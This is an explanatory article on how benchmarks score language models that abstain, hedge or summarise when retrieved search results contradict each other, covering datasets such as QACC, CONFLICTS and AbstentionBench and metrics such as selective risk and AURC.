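# Measuring calibrated abstention when retrieved documents contradict each other

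## What it means to abstain when the sources disagree

Calibrated abstention means withholding an answer when it is too unlikely to be correct, and answering otherwise. It matters for language models because they can write a fluent reply to almost any question, even without grounds for it. Many models now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches web pages or passages that match the user's question. The language model, called the reader, then writes a response using these documents and what it learned in training. Retrieval gives the reader more recent and specific information, but the documents may contradict each other.

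In June 2024, Liu, Ning and colleagues searched Google for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, as they report in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024). The top ten results contained evidence for three answers: July 2, 2011; June 17, 2003; and the end of the 2010s. Suppose a reader given these results answers July 2, 2011, with a confidence score of 0.6. The score should track how likely the answer is to be right, which can be checked only over many answers. If the reader is calibrated, about 60 of every 100 answers that it scores at 0.6 are correct. Whoever runs the system can then choose a threshold below which the reader abstains. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, it would give no date for the Lamar question.

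### Missing evidence, conflicting evidence and conflict with memory

The Lamar search is an example of inter-document conflict, in which two or more retrieved documents support answers that cannot all be correct as stated. This kind of conflict is easy to confuse with two other problems.

Abstaining because the retrieved documents disagree is different from abstaining because none of them contains the answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, illustrate the difference with a question about the world's tallest building. If none of the pages names the building, the ideal response in their scheme is "unanswerable". If one page names the Burj Khalifa and another names Taipei 101, the ideal response is "conflict". The distinction matters in practice because missing evidence gives the system a reason to search again, whereas a second search on a disputed point may only return more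 conflicting documents.

At other times the documents agree with one another but contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) has separate tasks for all three situations, with about 4,900 problems in total. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, lists the expected outputs: "unknown" when the answer is missing, "conflict" when passages disagree, and an answer that follows from the passage when the passage contradicts common knowledge. If a passage describes wood as magnetic, for example, the model should answer on that basis rather than abstain.

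In practice, a model's memory of its training data also affects how it handles conflicts among documents. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on questions with conflicting results, it did reasonably well on questions about people and much worse on times, places and "how" questions. They guess that well-known names occur often enough in the training data for the model to recognise the right candidate, while dates and places do not.

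Most tests of abstention do not target conflict between documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets covering six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It does not include a scenario in which documents contradict each other. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a context sufficient to answer a question with a copy missing the key information, and adds passages that contradict real-world knowledge. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading evidence. According to *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), research on knowledge conflicts has largely dealt with conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved text, and has paid less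 attention to disagreement within the retrieved text. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) counts only a handful of question-answering datasets with conflicting answers, since most datasets with several answers per question assume that the answers are compatible. A good score on a general abstention benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a reader will treat the Lamar results.

### What the reader can do, and what it costs the user

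The reader could reply with one date, "July 2, 2011". A single answer is quick to use, and if it is right, nothing serves the user better. If it is wrong, the user has no sign that the sources gave other dates, and people are poor at doubting an answer unprompted. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as participants without it, and nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the loss of accuracy follows largely from the design, and the near-disappearance of "I don't know" is the more informative result. Rewarding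 accuracy and penalizing errors restored some caution, but far from all of it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a user study of health questions, similarly found that people answered less accurately after seeing an AI-written overview that contained an incorrect answer.

A hedged answer, such as "probably July 2, 2011", gives the user a date to act on and a warning that it may be wrong. But it doesn't explain the doubt, so the user cannot tell whether pages disagree or a page is vague. The burden grows in long responses, where users must work out for themselves which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them (*U-Lens*, 2026). Signals of uncertainty also do not reliably make people more careful. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made users agree with the AI more. Showing it for the whole response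 did not raise agreement, but it lowered users' confidence in their own answers. Hedges also lose their value if they appear everywhere. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 unsatisfactory responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found frequent hedging on questions where the sources agreed.

A two-sided answer gives the competing dates and states that the sources differ, which lets the user check them. There is some indirect evidence that this helps. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people prepared responses to difficult questions. They found that supporting explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. But only three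 of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such inconsistencies, and these were flaws in the response itself, not fair reports of a disagreement.

Presenting both sides takes time and sometimes creates false balance. *Search Plurality* (2025), a proposal for search pages that display several perspectives, acknowledges that the format is poorly suited to quick factual lookups and that somebody has to decide which views to leave out. Cattan and colleagues give an example of a dispute not worth reporting. One source dates the release of the fifth season of *Prison Break* to May 30, 2017, but the season began on April 4 and ended on May 30. A response that gives both dates treats the mistake as equal to the correct answer.

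Finally, the reader can abstain by saying that the sources do not settle the question. This protects the user from a wrong date but also withholds the candidate dates that the search found. Here, abstention means only a response that gives no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any response that refrains from answering directly, including one with caveats or a partial answer. By their definition, many hedged and two-sided answers would count as abstentions, so abstention rates from different studies may not measure the same behaviour.

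### Two readers with the same accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a reader answers correctly. Two hypothetical readers receive the same 100 questions, many with conflicting documents. Reader A answers every question, guessing when the documents disagree. Reader B declines to answer when it cannot determine which document is reliable.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
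| Reader A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Reader B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% |

The two readers have the same accuracy, but a user who believes every answer ends up with 40 false beliefs from Reader A and five from Reader B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives no credit for either an abstention or an error. Worse, it rewards guessing. If Reader B guessed on the 35 questions it now declines and got one in five right, its accuracy would rise to 67%. A developer who picked models by accuracy alone would choose that version, even though it would give 33 wrong answers instead of five.

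A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how well it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two across models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that the relation depended on the dataset. Models with higher accuracy abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

Counting only correct abstentions can overrate a model that declines too readily. Park and Lee tested small models on questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Gemma correctly responded "unanswerable" to 52.41% of them and Llama 2 to only 2.8%. But Gemma also responded "unanswerable" to 28.59% of the questions whose documents did contain the answer, against 0.7% for Llama 2, so part of its higher score came from a general readiness to decline.

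Published accuracy figures on conflicting documents need reading with this in mind. Liu and colleagues gave three models the question with its search results and an instruction to provide a direct, concise answer. They then scored exact matches with the reference answer:

| Model | Results agree | Results conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.13% | 42.51% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.14% | 35.75% |
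| Phi-3 Medium | 51.98% | 42.51% |

All three did 9 to 17 percentage points worse when the sources conflicted. Some of the gap may exist because questions that attract conflicting answers are harder anyway. The test also did not allow for abstention. The instruction called for an answer, and the experiments excluded questions for which the annotators had found no correct answer in the results, where declining would have been most defensible.

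### How often search results conflict

The same study is usually cited for how common the problem is. Its dataset, QACC (Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts), has 1,510 questions from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset that labels questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. Liu and colleagues used only the unambiguous ones, which should each have a single factual answer. For each question, they retrieved up to ten Google results and kept the short snippets that Google displays under the links. One crowd worker per question read each snippet on its own, listed the different answers, matched the snippets to them and chose the answer that seemed correct. Only 12 of the 41 workers who took the entry exam passed.

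About 25% of the questions had at least two different answers in their results, 10% had at least three and 3% had at least four. At least half of the snippets supported one answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases, so a reader often cannot choose an answer by majority.

The 25% figure is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Liu and colleagues divided the data into three parts, in which the rate was 29%, 19% and 25%. When one of them relabelled 50 questions, agreement with the workers on whether a conflict existed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but a fair number of labels could still be disputed.

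QACC also defines conflict broadly, as any difference between the answers that single snippets yield. Liu and colleagues deliberately made this looser than logical contradiction. Their training material for workers includes a question about when Croatia finished third in the football World Cup. One snippet gives 1998, another gives 2022, and a third gives both. All three are correct, but the question counts as conflicting. Snippets can also appear to conflict because they omit context. Cattan and colleagues found that results for "When did Toyota first come?" gave the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, which the full pages showed were dates of different events in the company's history. Some later papers describe QACC's 25% figure more strictly than its definition allows or change what it measures. *ConflictScore* describes it as the share of questions that retrieve contradictory evidence, and *Prompt-Based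 Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* describes it as a share of retrieved contexts, though Liu and colleagues counted questions.

The rate of conflict depends most on which questions are included. In QACC, sources conflicted for about 20% of "who" questions and almost 40% of "how" questions. Expert annotators working with Cattan and colleagues flagged 65% of 458 queries as conflicting, but the queries came from datasets known for producing disagreement, and Cattan and colleagues warn that the figure does not reflect search results in general. The 65% also includes 115 queries whose sources gave different but compatible answers. If these are not counted as conflicts, the share drops to about 40%.

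The effect is plainest on AmbigQA, for which three studies report very different numbers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports detected conflicts for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions, compared with 25% for its unambiguous ones. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) turned AmbigQA's questions and answers into statements and searched only Wikipedia for contradictions. They confirmed contradictions for 4.0%, which is a lower bound because their search could have missed some. In a separate sample of Wikipedia facts, they found inconsistencies about three times as often in history articles as in mathematics articles, so an assistant for historians would probably encounter conflicts more often than one for mathematicians, even if both searched Wikipedia.

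## Which response counts as right for each kind of disagreement

To score abstention, benchmark designers label each question with the response the reader model should give, and the score is the share of responses that match the labels. Designers disagree about the right label when the retrieved documents contradict each other. One group may label a question "summarise both sides" and another may label it "abstain", so a response that passes in one benchmark can fail in the other.

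### Five categories and their expected responses

Cattan and colleagues built their benchmark, CONFLICTS, on the idea that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. They define five categories, with an expected behaviour for each:

| Category | Queries | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912. | Answer directly, without doubts or alternatives |
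| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Some pages recommend it, others warn against it. | Report the debate and summarise the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the latest figure; older ones are optional |
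| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date of the last episode. | Ignore the wrong page |

Complementary information and conflicting opinions can look alike. Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably accept them all at once, and conflicting if not. In police work, "CI" can stand for "confidential informant" or "circle inspector", and both are correct. Opinions on fasting conflict, because a doctor cannot both recommend it to a patient and advise against it. A response fails if it presents the two meanings of "CI" as a dispute or leaves out the dispute about fasting.

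None of the five expected behaviours in CONFLICTS is abstention. Cattan and colleagues also removed 18 queries for which the search had found no relevant source, where abstaining would have been easiest to defend. CONFLICTS can therefore test whether a reader answers plainly or reports a disagreement when it should, but not whether it abstains when it should.

Of the 458 queries, 162 come from ConflictingQA, a set of controversial yes/no questions. Another 146 come from SituatedQA, whose answers depend on place or time, and 95 come from FreshQA, whose answers change quickly. The other 55 come from QACC. Each query has about nine Google results, and each result includes the snippet and the most relevant passage from the page.

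Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. So that the annotators didn't have to read every page in full, Cattan and colleagues showed them a short answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each result and told them to treat it as an optional hint. The annotators could choose "Other" for a conflict that fitted none of the categories, but they never did. When a question had a single correct answer, they wrote it down.

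Five cases of misinformation are too few to support any conclusion about that category. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines already keep most false pages out of the top ten. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked around the shortage by taking 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewriting one result for each to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model than those in the original tests, correctly labelled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation and wrongly labelled 3% of the unaltered ones.

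### How well readers match the expected behaviour

Cattan and colleagues scored responses in three ways. The first score is the share of a response's factual sentences that the search results support. The second, used only for the 228 queries with a single correct answer, records whether the response contains that answer. The third records whether the response shows the behaviour expected for the query's category, with a language model acting as judge. For each response, the judge received the query, a description of the category and its expected behaviour, and a few examples of passing and failing responses, then answered yes or no. On 100 examples, it matched human judgments 89% of the time.

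Small differences in presentation can determine this third score. When asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, one reader answered 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources gave more than 260. That response failed. Another reader answered 279 as of March 2024, then listed older figures with their dates, and passed. Both responses list several numbers, but only the second makes clear which is current.

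The table below shows how often six model configurations from 2024 and 2025 behaved as expected. In the first column, the models received only an instruction to answer from the search results. In the second, they also received the correct category of conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Correct category given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 88.6% |
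| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 68.3% | 89.3% |

Giving the readers the correct category raises their scores by about 24 percentage points on average. So the readers could evidently write suitable responses but often didn't recognise which kind was suitable. Other scores fit this explanation. With the plain prompt, the readers included the correct answer in 87 to 92% of responses to questions that had one. But when Cattan and colleagues asked models to name the category, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right only 65.3% of the time.

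In practice nobody hands the reader the correct category, so Cattan and colleagues also tried two prompts that made it work out the category itself. In the two-step version, the model first named the category and then wrote a response with that label in view. In the one-step version, it did both at once. The average gains were 9 and 5.5 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, they published a breakdown by category:

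| Category | Plain | Two-step | One-step | Correct category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |

With the plain prompt, the reader handled barely a third of the debated questions as expected. It usually failed by giving only one side, or by giving several but strongly favouring one. The two-step prompt doubled the score. On questions where the sources agreed, however, the two-step prompt lowered the score by almost four points and the one-step prompt lowered it by more than seven. These losses fit the needless hedging already described, since a reader looking for conflict seems to find some where there is none.

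For this model, the whole benefit of the conflict-aware prompts comes from debated questions, where the gain of 37 points is much larger than the losses elsewhere. Debated questions make up a quarter of the queries in CONFLICTS, but a real search assistant may receive far fewer. The category scores imply that without them, the plain prompt would score about 79%, the two-step prompt 78% and the one-step prompt 75%. A developer whose users mostly ask for dates and figures might do better with the plain prompt.

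### The same model under a different judge

In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 406 of the queries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and the original plain prompt. The model behaved as expected 87.9% of the time, compared with the 65.7% that Cattan and colleagues had reported for the same model. On conflicting opinions, the rate was 82.4%. The original 36.2% was for the version with thinking on, although Cattan and colleagues saw similar trends in their other models.

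Khatri and colleagues attribute the 22-point jump to grading rather than to a better model. Their judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it had different instructions, with only one passing and one failing example, and it graded more generously. Google may also have changed the hosted model since 2025. In a rerun of the classification test, the model named the correct category for 60.7% of the queries, down from the published 65.3%. Either way, the higher score is weak evidence that readers have learned to handle debated questions.

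Khatri and colleagues then had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade the same responses:

| What the reader received | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No category | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Category predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Correct category | 95.3% | 96.8% |

Supplying the correct category helps under both judges, but by six or seven points rather than the 22 originally reported for this model. Supplying the predicted category helps only under the first judge; under the second, the difference between 91.1% and 89.7% could be due to chance. The evidence for making a reader classify the conflict before it answers is therefore weaker than the 2025 results suggested.

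The agreement figures for these judges also need careful interpretation. Two people graded 100 of the responses and agreed on 92%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. The first judge also matched the human majority on 92%, but with a kappa of only 0.46. This kappa is low because about 90% of the responses passed, so a judge that approved everything would have matched people about 90% of the time. The original figure of 0.89 is also a raw agreement rate, and it has the same weakness if most of those 100 examples passed or most failed. Khatri and colleagues' judges also didn't see the search results, so they could check that a response presented two sides, but not that the sources had taken those sides.

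Newer models are somewhat better at recognising the category. Gemini 3.8 Flash named it correctly for 70.0% of the 406 queries, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Khatri and colleagues also tested eleven "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, and most were several times cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the best system misclassifies 30% of the queries, and some of those mistakes would lead a reader to report a nonexistent debate or hide a real one.

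### The same questions with the label "abstain"

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, reused all 458 queries with different labels. Their paper is about a training method in which a model learns to compare two chains of reasoning and pick the more trustworthy one. They trained on mathematics and wanted to know whether the skill would carry over to unreliable sources. For that test they reduced the five categories to three tasks:

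- 166 questions to answer normally, made up of the 161 without conflict and the five with misinformation
- 62 questions to answer with the newest information
- 230 questions on which to abstain, made up of all the complementary and conflicting-opinion items

The right response for half of the benchmark thus changed from "explain the different answers" to "decline", on the grounds that these questions have no single agreed answer. Li and colleagues prompted the model to look for one answer that essentially everyone would accept, to write "I don't know" if there was none, and to prefer abstaining when in doubt.

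Each model wrote its reasoning and then put a short final answer in a marked box. A program searched only the box for phrases such as "I don't know", "no consensus" or "insufficient information". On the 230 relabelled questions, an answer without such a phrase counted as wrong, even if it fairly described both sides.

This labelling makes some sense when software passes a single value to another program, because a wrong value there may do more damage than a missing one. It is harder to defend for complementary information. A reader that finds both meanings of "CI" has two correct answers, and would withhold both by answering "I don't know".

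The mix of labels also favours readers that decline a lot. A program that printed "I don't know" for every question would be right on 230 of 458, or 50.2%. Li and colleagues tested six versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored between 43.0% and 55.1%. Their own method came first overall, but the untrained base model did best on the relabelled questions, with 42.1% against 35.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the base model's tendency to abstain, though it also abstained on questions it should have answered.

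### When a balanced answer counts as an abstention

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains subjective and ambiguous questions like many of those in CONFLICTS, though it does not cover conflicting documents. Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response is an abstention. Under its instructions, an appropriate abstention on a subjective question, or on one that leaves out a necessary detail, can be "a well-rounded statement that includes multiple perspectives". A response to an ambiguous question can answer every possible reading and still count as an abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity.

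Two of the datasets behind CONFLICTS also appear in AbstentionBench, with different labels. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues applied the label "should abstain" to SituatedQA questions that don't say which country they are about. For CONFLICTS, Cattan and colleagues drew 105 queries from the same geographic subset and expected a response that combined the answers when the retrieved results gave compatible answers for different places. Kirichenko and colleagues left out SituatedQA's questions about time because these usually have several answers rather than none, but the same reason could apply to questions that have one answer per country.

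FreshQA and CONFLICTS label questions with changed answers differently because only CONFLICTS gives the model search results. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA and marked a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed, since a model trained earlier could not know the new one. In CONFLICTS, the model should find the latest answer in the search results. Both labels are reasonable, but a model that learned from FreshQA to decline questions about recent events would do badly on CONFLICTS.

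The AbstentionBench judge was right on 88% of a sample of human-annotated responses. The annotators had first sorted responses into full, partial and no abstention, but the judge can only output yes or no, so its verdict doesn't distinguish a refusal from a balanced answer. Its instructions also include a label for whether the model was supposed to abstain. They note that this label may be wrong, but it may still bias the judge towards the expected result.

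Some of the labels are doubtful. Li and colleagues searched AbstentionBench for items on which four of their own models all contradicted the label. All four did so on about a third of the items in two datasets, MoralChoice and MediQ. In one MoralChoice item, the model is told to answer A or B on whether to help a friend unload a van of stolen art, but abstention is labeled as the right response. The four models had the same type of training and may share mistakes, so their agreement does not prove the labels wrong, though the individual examples are persuasive.

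Removing the two datasets with faulty labels raised the F1 score of all five 14-billion-parameter models by about five points but didn't change their ranking. (F1 combines the share of a model's abstentions that were called for with the share of called-for abstentions that it made.) A different rule for two-sided answers can change the ranking as well as the scores.

### One answer under three rules

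Suppose a reader responds to the question about fasting and diabetes with "The sources disagree. Some small studies found that fasting led to weight loss and a lower need for insulin, but other guidance advises people with diabetes against it." The table compares this response with two alternatives. For AbstentionBench, the table assumes the label "should abstain", which Kirichenko and colleagues consider right for subjective questions.

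| Response | CONFLICTS | CONFLICTS as relabelled in 2026 | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-sided answer above | Pass | Fail | Pass, as an abstention |
| "I don't know" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Yes, fasting is beneficial" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three rules reject the one-sided answer, which hides the dispute, but they differ on what the reader should do instead. Under the relabelled version, the grade can depend on a single phrase, because a reader that wrote the two-sided answer as its reasoning and then put "no consensus" in the box would pass. Li and colleagues applied both the stricter and the looser reading in one paper. When they ran AbstentionBench, their judge's instructions allowed several perspectives to count as an abstention.

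The choice of rule can change which of two readers scores higher on the 115 debated questions in CONFLICTS. If one reader always summarises both sides and the other always declines, the first scores 100% and the second 0% under the original labels. The relabelling reverses these scores, and the AbstentionBench rule gives both readers 100%.

Conclusions about prompts also depend on the scoring rule. The two-step prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on debated questions from 36.2% to 73.3% because it produced more balanced summaries. Under the relabelled version, those summaries would score zero and the prompt would appear useless. The AbstentionBench rule would count the same change as a large improvement in abstention, even though the reader declined no additional questions.

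Conclusions about training depend just as much on which response counts as right. The untrained Qwen3 model led on the relabelled questions because it often wrote "I don't know", and all of those responses would be marked wrong under the original labels. Its 42.1% also cannot be compared with Gemini's 36.2%, even though both figures describe performance on disputed questions from the same benchmark. Qwen3's figure counts refusals on both complementary and debated questions, while Gemini's counts summaries.

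### Scoring refusal separately

A benchmark can avoid some of this confusion by separating the decision to answer from the form of the answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the five categories and expected behaviours of CONFLICTS but added a refusal label, which applies only when the documents are insufficient to support an answer. They consider refusing whenever sources disagree no better than answering confidently and wrongly, because a carefully worded answer is often possible. Under their rules, the two-sided answer about fasting counts as correct, and "I don't know" counts as a mistaken refusal.

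Their test set has 736 questions, 608 answerable and 128 unanswerable. It includes 37 cases of misinformation, more than seven times as many as CONFLICTS. They report four scores separately: whether the reader refused when it should have, whether its answer followed the expected behaviour, whether the cited documents supported its claims, and whether it adopted the correct answer as its own conclusion.

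Scoring refusal separately reveals weaknesses that a combined score would hide. With a 40-word prompt, an untuned Mistral 7B correctly refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions, giving it a refusal F1 of 0, but it still scored 0.727 for expected behaviour. Mishra and colleagues then trained it to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering or refusing. Refusal F1 rose to 0.839, while expected behaviour rose only to 0.786. The expected-behaviour score alone would therefore understate how much the training improved the model's ability to refuse.

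Expected behaviour was also the hardest of the four to grade. People who screened the test questions agreed on the category of conflict with a kappa of 0.92, but those who graded the responses agreed on whether a response suited its category with a kappa of only 0.67. On expected behaviour, the panel of three judge models agreed with people at 0.41, compared with 0.78 on factual support and 0.79 on the correct conclusion. Refusal needed no judge, because the reader had to refuse with a fixed sentence that a program could recognise.

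## Coverage, accuracy and the curve that relates them

Once a benchmark defines which responses count as correct, it can measure how well a reader decides when to answer. The usual method, called selective prediction, has the reader attempt every question and then withholds answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold, as in the Lamar example. Raising the threshold withholds more answers and, if the scores are informative, removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

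### The threshold rule

Statisticians have studied classifiers that may decline since the 1950s, but most current work takes its definitions from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a system as a pair of functions. The function f produces an answer for an input x, and the function g decides whether to release it, with g(x) = 1 for "answer" and 0 for "decline". Two quantities describe the pair, where E stands for an average over all inputs:

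coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)]

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among answered questions. Selective accuracy is one minus that rate.

Their paper is theoretical and asks, among other things, how much a system can answer while guaranteeing that it never errs. For some problems the answer is nothing at all. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, made the scheme practical for neural networks by building g from a confidence score κ and a threshold θ: the system answers if κ(x) ≥ θ and declines otherwise. On a test set, both quantities become simple counts:

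coverage = answers with confidence of at least θ ÷ all questions

selective risk = wrong answers with confidence of at least θ ÷ answers with confidence of at least θ

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as θ decreases. It can show that one confidence score is better than another even when the answers are the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on one image classifier. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% using the network's own top probability and more than 20% using a score based on repeated noisy runs.

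### Ten questions in order of confidence

Suppose a reader answers ten questions, and a grader marks the answers, from most to least confident, as right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. The last column of the table shows the results if the grader marks the third answer right instead.

| Rank | Grade | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk if the third answer is right |
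|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 30% | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | Wrong | 60% | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 0.500 | 0.400 |

A developer who wants a single number can read one point off the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes finding either the highest coverage for a given risk or the lowest risk for a given coverage. Coverage at a target accuracy is usually defined as the largest coverage that meets the target. With the original grades, coverage at 80% accuracy is 50%, because the top five answers include one error and any larger set has a risk above 0.2. The risk also exceeds 0.2 at 30% and 40% coverage, so a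 program that stopped the first time the risk passed 0.2 would report 20% instead.

Kamath, Jia and Liang used this measure in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They tested BERT-base, a very small model by today's standards, which they trained on one question-answering dataset. Half of the test questions came from other datasets. When the model answered only if its own probability passed a threshold, it could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Using a separate small model, trained to predict when BERT was wrong, raised this to 56.1%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 74.9%.

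To summarise the whole curve, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers and n is the number of questions, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

A lower AURC is better. In the example, the AURC is 0.272, the average of the ten selective risks. If the reader had ranked its five right answers above its five wrong ones, the AURC would have been 0.177, the lowest possible for a reader that gets half its answers wrong. Random ordering gives an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, here 0.5.

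Another common summary, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 21 of them, so ROC-AUC is 0.84. A value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance.

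All these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence score would ruin the reader's calibration but leave its risk-coverage curve unchanged, if the threshold were halved too. A reader that scored every answer in the example 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, since half are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### One disputed label

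Suppose the retrieved documents disagree on the third question. The reader summarised both sides, which was marked wrong because the benchmark's label was "abstain". If the label called for a summary, as in CONFLICTS, the same response would be right. Changing only the label lowers AURC from 0.272 to 0.129 and raises coverage at 80% accuracy from 50% to 70%.

The size of the effect depends on the disputed answer's rank. If the grader had instead accepted the tenth answer, accuracy would have risen by the same ten percentage points, but AURC would have fallen only to 0.262 and coverage at 80% accuracy would have stayed at 50%. An error at rank 3 counts toward eight of the ten selective risks, including those with small denominators, whereas an error at rank 10 counts toward only the last.

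This is a problem for contested questions because a reader may take one side, or describe both, with high confidence. The most disputable labels would then fall at the top of the confidence ranking, where they affect AURC most. The problem persists in larger benchmarks. In a set of 458 questions, the size of CONFLICTS, an error at the top rank adds about 0.015 to AURC, roughly ten times as much as an error in the middle. Relabelling the five most confident answers from wrong to right would lower AURC by 0.059 and raise accuracy by only 1.1 points.

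*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in real image-classification data. It compares two systems' confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The system with better accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were very confident and drove up its area. Traub and colleagues inspected the images behind both systems' most confident errors and found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels.

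A benchmark with contested questions should report its curve under each defensible labelling, or at least have people recheck the most confident errors. Rechecking only errors introduces bias because it can raise the score but never lower it, so people should also recheck the most confident correct answers.

### What the area hides

AURC combines how often the answers are right with how well the confidence scores order them, which a developer may want to know separately. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. The lowest AURC the example reader could reach, even with perfect ordering, is 0.177. A reader with 90% accuracy and random confidence scores would average 0.1, which is better. The second reader may be the correct choice for a user who wants few errors, even though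 it would choose which questions to abstain on at random.

The heavy weight on early errors can also reverse a comparison. Two more hypothetical readers, C and D, give ten answers each. C is wrong at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and D is wrong at ranks 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader C | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 |
| Reader D | 60% | 0.58 | 0.296 |

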